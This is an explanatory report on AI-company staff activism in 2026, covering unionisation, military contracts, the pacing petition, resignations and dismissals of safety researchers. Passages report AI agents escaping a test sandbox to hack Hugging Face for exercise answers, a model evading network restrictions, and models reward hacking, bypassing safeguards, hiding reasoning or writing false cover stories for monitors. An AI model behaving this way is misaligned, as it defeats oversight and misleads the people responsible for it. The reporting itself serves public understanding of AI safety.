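Google finalised its "any lawful purpose" deal with the Pentagon in late April. While it was preparing the deal, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind in London voted on whether to seek recognition for their union. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that 98 percent of them were in favour. Only existing union members took part, though some headlines made it sound as if DeepMind's whole British staff had voted. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize".

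On 5 May the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 employees. The campaigners wanted to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using DeepMind's technology, a much broader demand than Anthropic's two limits. One worker told the Guardian of fears that AI would "empower authoritarianism" at home and abroad (Carroll, 2026, *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise*).

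Talks about voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles such disputes, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a binding ballot. A CWU officer said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

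As of 1 December, the ballot had not taken place, but organisers expected it soon. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) says the ballot covers 1,200 employees and the union will win if more people vote yes than no. The organisers hope more than half will vote. If 601 did, 301 yes votes would be enough, or about a quarter of the employees. If the union won, Google would have to negotiate with it, which it never had to do with the minority union its American employees formed in 2021.

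The organisers want an agreement that lets employees refuse projects for ethical reasons, such as technology that could help a government kill civilians indiscriminately. They may struggle to get one, because the compulsory bargaining procedure in British law covers pay, hours and holidays. Google could negotiate over those and decline to discuss military work. Even if Google granted a right to refuse, it could give the work to willing employees in London or California. The right would protect individual consciences, but it would threaten a contract only if many people with scarce skills used it.

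### Why one refusal was not enough

In 2018 Google's staff had to persuade their managers to give up the Maven contract. In 2026 Anthropic's managers took the risk themselves, to defend a much narrower position than the Maven petitioners had wanted. Employees at other companies then tried to stop their employers from replacing Anthropic. The Maven organisers had hoped that a refusal at one company would encourage refusals at others, but they had no joint campaign aimed at the companies most likely to take over the work.

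A simple model shows what such a campaign could achieve. Suppose four companies could supply the Pentagon, which needs only one. A company values preventing a particular use at W, would lose V by refusing to allow it, and thinks there is a chance r that all its rivals will refuse too. Refusing prevents the use only if every company does it, so the company should refuse if rW is greater than V.

In an invented example where W is $1 billion and V is $200 million, the company refuses only if r is above 20 percent. If it thinks each of its three rivals has an independent 50 percent chance of refusing, r is 12.5 percent, and it signs the contract. If a joint letter persuades it that each rival's chance is 70 percent, r rises to about 34 percent, and it refuses, even though its principles and the value of the contract are unchanged.

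Reliable information can also have the opposite effect. If one rival is certain to sign, r is zero and a refusal prevents nothing. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that the military would use xAI's model, Grok, and the letter's organisers had recruited only at Google and OpenAI. Executives who agreed among themselves to refuse might also have broken antitrust law, which restricts boycotts by competitors.

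The punishment of Anthropic made refusing much more expensive. If V rises from $200 million to $2 billion in the example, the company should sign even if it is sure that all its rivals will refuse.

The model leaves out reasons to refuse that do not depend on rivals. A company may not want to take part in something it thinks is wrong, even if others do, which seems closer to Amodei's position. It may also expect to lose staff by signing. If S is the harm from losing them, the company should refuse when rW + S is greater than V. Open letters mainly affect r, while resignations and a strong union increase S. OpenAI probably expected S to be small, and one prominent resignation would have done little to change that.

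Replacing a supplier also takes time. The government gave itself six months to remove Claude, so even one company's refusal caused some delay and expense.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Trump said the United States would not let Anthropic "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". There is a strong democratic argument for this position. Voters elect the president and Congress and hold them accountable for the use of force, but they did not elect Amodei or the people who signed the letters and cannot remove them. DeepMind's London staff are even less accountable to American voters. A supplier that can forbid two uses could later forbid a third because its engineers oppose a particular war.

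Commanders also have to know that software will work when they need it. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a separate version for national security work but kept the two limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses after the sale.

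Supporters of the Pentagon can add that the limits were unnecessary. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). They can also argue that if American companies hold back, countries whose companies cannot refuse their governments may get better weapons. Amodei cannot easily dismiss this point, because he wants democracies to use AI to defeat autocratic adversaries.

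In his reply, Amodei conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values. The employees can add that a company does not set policy by refusing a sale, because the government can buy from someone else, as it did. Elected politicians also disagreed with each other, and some members of Congress called on the administration to back down.

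"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The government's own lawyers usually decide what the law permits, often in secret, and surveillance law was written before a machine could read everyone's messages. If the Pentagon wanted neither use, accepting the two limits would have restricted it little in practice. It refused because it did not want a company to have a say, and perhaps because it expected disputes about borderline cases.

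The argument about adversaries depends on whether the weapons work. An unreliable autonomous weapon could attack the wrong target or the soldiers using it. The people who build the models are better placed than most generals to judge a weapon's reliability, but outsiders would have more reason to believe them if the companies published the relevant tests.

The democratic argument is most convincing when a supplier might restrict a product that soldiers already depend on. It is much less convincing as a reason to ban contractors from unrelated business with that supplier. DeepMind's campaigners want the company to withdraw from military work altogether. The military would then not depend on it, so the problem of unreliable suppliers would hardly arise. But the argument about adversaries is stronger against these campaigners, because withdrawal would also rule out uses that almost everyone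 considers legitimate defence.

### What staff pressure changed

Anthropic had been resisting the Pentagon's terms since the previous autumn, and the joint letter was a response to its position, so the letters cannot explain its refusal. Amodei may have known that many of his staff would be angry if he gave in, but no public evidence shows how much that influenced him.

At OpenAI, staff pressure may have affected what Altman promised. He told both employees and the press that he wanted the same limits as Anthropic, and he had good reason to reassure employees who might leave. But the letter did not stop the deal. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave in 2023, but perhaps 1 percent signed this letter, which contained no threats.

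Google's agreement two months later is stronger evidence that the letters failed. Campaigners at Google had more time, hundreds of signatures and the chief scientist's sympathy. But the company had rebuilt its military business since 2018 and was competing with Amazon and Microsoft for defence contracts. Anthropic's experience had also just shown that refusing could harm a company.

Anthropic's partial success in court owes more to its own lawsuit than to the employees' brief. Industry associations, civil liberties groups and retired senior officers also supported the company, and outsiders filed 15 briefs in the Washington case alone. When Lin first blocked some of the government's measures in March, she noted that many outside briefs described harm to the public, including less open discussion of AI safety. The employees could speak about that from experience, so their brief may have helped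 a little. It did not persuade the majority in Washington, who had to interpret a supply-chain statute.

Customers probably mattered less to the outcome than one might expect from the sums involved. The industry associations had an obvious interest in limiting the government's power to blacklist a supplier, whatever they thought of autonomous weapons. But Anthropic's reported losses led neither the company to give up its limits nor the Pentagon to relent.

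The Washington ruling also makes future campaigns harder. Staff at OpenAI and Google had asked for the kind of limits that got Anthropic excluded. As long as the ruling stands, their managers can reply that the company might lose all its Pentagon business if it writes such limits into a military product.

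## July to December 2026: staff at AI companies call for slower development

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents used a previously unknown flaw in a server to get from their isolated network to a machine with internet access. They attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the exercises. The attacks lasted four days and also targeted a second company, Modal Labs, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

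Months earlier, according to the New York Times, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated this account in a letter to OpenAI in October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

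The two employees were warning of a hidden risk, since only insiders could know how closely OpenAI watched its tests. As with Roger Boisjoly's warning about the space shuttle, an accident later confirmed it. In late October OpenAI said it had replayed the incident to its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. An attack is easier to catch once it has been studied, but the result suggests that the employees had found a real gap.

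### A petition that employers endorsed

On 28 July, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

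On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and about 90 more people had signed a day later. Three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed said 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI, about four times as many as signed the February letter on military uses of AI.

In *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Metz and Ghaffary named Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, among the signatories. Four other Anthropic founders also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* adds that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the petition.

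Anthropic endorsed the employees' call the same day. OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Sam Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to slow down to give society time to prepare (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment.

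The signatories disagreed about what they wanted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised the right-to-warn letter in 2024, signed but said he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing development would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, attributes this breadth to the letter's wording. People who thought governments should prepare to slow AI development could sign even if they opposed slowing it now, and without endorsing any particular view of how bad the dangers were.

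It is debatable whether this was dissent, since the petition contained no request to any employer. Signing carried little risk at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed. In the threshold model, even people who would never join a protest will sign a list with their boss's name on it, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how strongly signers felt. Signing was slightly riskier for staff at Google and Meta.

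The employers had their own reasons to support the petition, because doing so required nothing of them until the government acted, and a government scheme would also bind their rivals.

But the signatories were also publicly admitting that their employers could not be relied on to slow down alone. John Schulman, an OpenAI founder who now works at the start-up Thinking Machines, said the petition was valuable because it created "common knowledge". Many researchers may privately worry about the pace of development without knowing how many colleagues agree, and they can find out from a public list. The petition also gave staff a statement to hold their companies to, much as a reporter later used Polaroid's 1970 policy to show that the company's distributor had broken it. Although the petition was closer to joint lobbying than to protest, it made later protest easier.

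### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A New York Times article carried by The Irish Times, which drew on interviews with a dozen AI company employees, quotes his colleagues' reactions in a group chat. One wrote, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote approvingly that "Jacob took the group chat public".

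Coxon said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his concern, but that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing". His message had an effect because he said openly what many people in the industry had already said in private, which made it easier for others to speak openly too.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), wrote the same day that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". On the Friday, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". All three spoke under their own names while still working for companies they were warning about.

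Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody can check it the way they could check a claim about a skipped test. A colleague with the same access might put the chance at 1 percent or at 50. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) quotes a more specific argument that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI made that month. Selsam thought that models were getting so good at detecting observation that researchers were losing the ability to learn how they behave unobserved. If he is right, passing a safety evaluation is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and an insider who leaks a reassuring result may mislead people unintentionally.

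Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Unlike the July petition, it targets employers directly. Mishkin suggested that people considering leaving should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying", which is Hirschman's choice between exit and voice. A standing group can still be asking about a promise a year later, whereas someone who resigns gets attention for a week or two.

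Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, collected filmed testimonies. Film can show how serious a speaker is about a warning, but a speaker who is not allowed to reveal confidential results still has to ask viewers to trust them.

### The pauses and pledges by date

The table lists the companies' main pauses and pledges alongside other events of the time. Most of the incident dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

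| Date in 2026 | Staff action, incident or outside pressure | Pause or pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 28 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack; staff publish their petition | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the idea of pacing |
| 30 July to 5 August | Anthropic and Meta disclose that their models also hacked outside organisations | – |
| 8 to 12 September | Coxon resigns and colleagues speak out; a Senate investigation of OpenAI becomes public | Amodei calls for slower progress; Altman agrees and promises to let outside evaluators in |
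| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gets round its network restrictions | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI researchers have voiced concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI halts the model's rollout |
| 19 November | Anthropic sells shares to the public for the first time | – |
| 24 to 30 November | Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models; Democrats demand restrictions | Anthropic delays training its next model until at least January |

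### How much staff pressure explains

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". AI workers had spent that week urging their executives to pause. At a staff meeting, Altman had said that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had recognised safety standards.

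The timing suggests staff had some influence, but Amodei was already moving in this direction. In June Anthropic had said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI work, and in July he had signed the petition. The first reason he gave in September was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. There was also pressure from Washington. Two days before his essay appeared, International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported the Senate's investigation of OpenAI.

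OpenAI's September pause has a simpler explanation than staff pressure. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed it had stopped because a research model broke through its network isolation. Staff pressure may have made managers more willing to stop, but the breach would have been a good reason to do so even if no staff had complained.

The best evidence of staff influence is the halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which KTVU attributes to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. If KTVU is right, the researchers got a model held back by reporting what they had found, without petitioning or resigning. Internal reporting should achieve this, but without press coverage the case would not have appeared on any list of successful dissent.

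Anthropic's delay of its next model is harder to explain. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted it. The Axios report of 24 November cannot have prompted it either, because an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios for that article that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve its security, presumably the same delay. The remaining possible explanations are Amodei's own judgement, the views of his staff and the expectation of new laws. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes that sweeping Democratic victories in the November elections had made safety legislation more likely. If Anthropic expected such legislation, it had good reason to show what a workable law would look like.

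In September both companies were planning to sell shares to the public within a year, which could have made them either more or less willing to pause. A pause would delay the products that investors were paying for, but another escaped model during a sale could scare investors away. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November, in the largest such offering on record, and gave details of its delay 11 days later. A cynical interpretation is that it waited until it had the money. Its shares rose more than 10 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously object to the delay, although the shares had fallen the week before and other news about the company was circulating.

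Staff can also influence companies without protesting, by choosing where to work. Amodei wrote in November that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what candidates value. Amodei also has an interest in giving this account, because it makes Anthropic's commercial success sound good for everyone's safety. Still, it fits Belfield's findings on the bargaining power of researchers with scarce skills.

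The staff's influence probably can't be separated from the leaders' own views, because each affects the other. Employees speak more freely when they expect the chief executive to agree, as the research on gay employee groups found, and few chief executives have been as open about AI's dangers as Amodei. The incidents explain when OpenAI stopped. Staff pressure seems to have had more effect on what executives would say in public, and on whether people inside the companies thought it respectable to ask for a slowdown.

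### Competition and antitrust law

Two people told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust problems if they agreed to pause together. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually harm customers. It makes no general exception for agreements with a good purpose. A company can normally announce its own delay, but it has no assurance that rivals will follow.

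This helps to explain why the July petition went to the government. If Congress required every company to wait, a company that waited would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. Staff and employers had both turned to the government, but President Trump called the September appeals for a slowdown a "HOAX" that would weaken the United States against China.

How much a company loses by delaying alone depends on how close its competitors are. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would erase about half of a three-month lead.

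Anthropic's waiting periods show how much competition limits what one company will do. In November, the company said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei asked Congress to make all developers wait 60 to 90 days.

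If AI-assisted research took 120 days to produce each new model, waiting 14 days before using that model would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and slow progress by about 10 percent. Waiting 90 days would lengthen it to 210 days and slow progress by about 43 percent. The actual slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

A law would bind only companies in the United States, and Chinese start-ups have also produced competitive models. Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the United States needs an international agreement because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research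 as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe, which no safety evaluation can yet settle.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside testing organisation, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the three researchers, she also coined the term "pacing".

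OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Constantin reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers said they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

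About a week after the dismissals they wrote to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI. In that letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate account for each of them:

- Korbak had dealt with outsiders during an investigation that had no precedent, while OpenAI was still working out its rules. He had tried to follow the policies as they then stood, and the outside investigators would not have trusted the company without close contact.
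- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to inspection. Board members and senior executives knew about this work. He had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again.

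Wang's case, as she describes it, does not involve outside organisations, so no single explanation covers all three dismissals. The researchers also denied giving The Information a story about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own work. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board that OpenAI had never raised with them.

These accounts come from people defending their reputations, but they are specific enough to check. Wang's requests to the IT department should have dates, and Balesni's managers should remember whether he asked them. OpenAI's statement was too general for outsiders to test.

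The letter ended with three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to drop it.
2. It should preserve monitorability. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, which lets people or software look for signs of cheating or deception. As long as safety depends on this, companies should not adopt designs that make the reasoning harder to read.
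3. It should publicly support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

Wang wrote afterwards that OpenAI's leaders were saying they strongly agreed with the letter. Clear written rules would be better evidence of agreement than general statements. She also urged employees to "take a stand now", warning that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". The people who wrote the letter thought that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. Many people at the two leading companies still talked to journalists in November, but anonymously, whereas several had used their own names in September.

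The 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to outside groups.

The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". Whistleblowing involves disclosing something, but the researchers said in their defence that they had disclosed nothing confidential and had worked with outsiders as part of their jobs. The two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring are a better example, at least under the wider definition that includes internal reports.

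The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. According to the account OpenAI published on 18 November, the pause had ended on 1 October, four weeks before the lawmakers wrote. Unless part of the pause was still in force, members of Congress who were following the company closely did not know that it had resumed training.

### Working with evaluators or disclosing secrets

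Outside evaluators can do little without confidential information, so a company that invites them in has to let its staff share some. Suppose an evaluator asks how a group of agents reached the internet. A researcher may send the logs if her company has approved both the evaluator and the release of that material, but she breaks the rules if she sends them to a friend at another safety organisation, even for good reasons.

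Many conversations fall between these two. She might describe an explanation of the agents' behaviour, only in general terms, and ask the friend whether it sounds plausible. She considers this a technical discussion, but her manager knows which unreleased model the explanation is about and thinks she has revealed something about it. There may not yet be a rule to settle the matter when the kind of investigation is new.

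The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to show whether the researchers passed on secrets. People in security-conscious jobs have a good reason to use such messages, since a stolen phone then reveals less. Ilya Sutskever used disappearing email in 2023 to send OpenAI's directors his evidence against Altman.

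OpenAI has to keep some of this information from attackers and competitors, but vague rules also do harm. Cautious employees will share less than the company would allow, and evaluators will miss things as a result. Employees who guess wrong about what they may share have little legal protection, because American whistleblower statutes do not cover reports to private evaluators.

Embedding evaluators inside the company would remove part of the problem, because a researcher could talk to them almost as she talks to colleagues. The dispute would then be over what the evaluators are allowed to tell the public.

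### Disagreements over unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in tests.

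They described two technical problems. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced models had also hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The dismissed researchers had warned about this loss of monitorability a month before.

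The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems. Others wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, or to stop training new ones. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit before safety.

The report has many more sources than the Financial Times had for its 2025 article on OpenAI's testing, but, as is common with anonymous sources, they gave few details that an outsider could check. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the safety staff or most of it. Some of what they said is consistent with public events, such as the Hugging Face attack, which unreleased models carried out. The company statements that Mills quotes do not deny that the models are hard to control. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic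 said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company could still use it for its own research, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. Internal use makes the public more dependent on insiders, because only staff and invited evaluators can examine an unreleased model.

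*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Democrats reacted within a day. Senator Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Casar saying that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Public testimony would give the employees' claims more weight, but witnesses would lose the anonymity that had allowed them to talk.

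A second Axios article, on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees held a different view. They had come to expect that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (those far more capable than people) instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern it.

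On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and to let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI employees had been telling Axios something similar.

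Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January.
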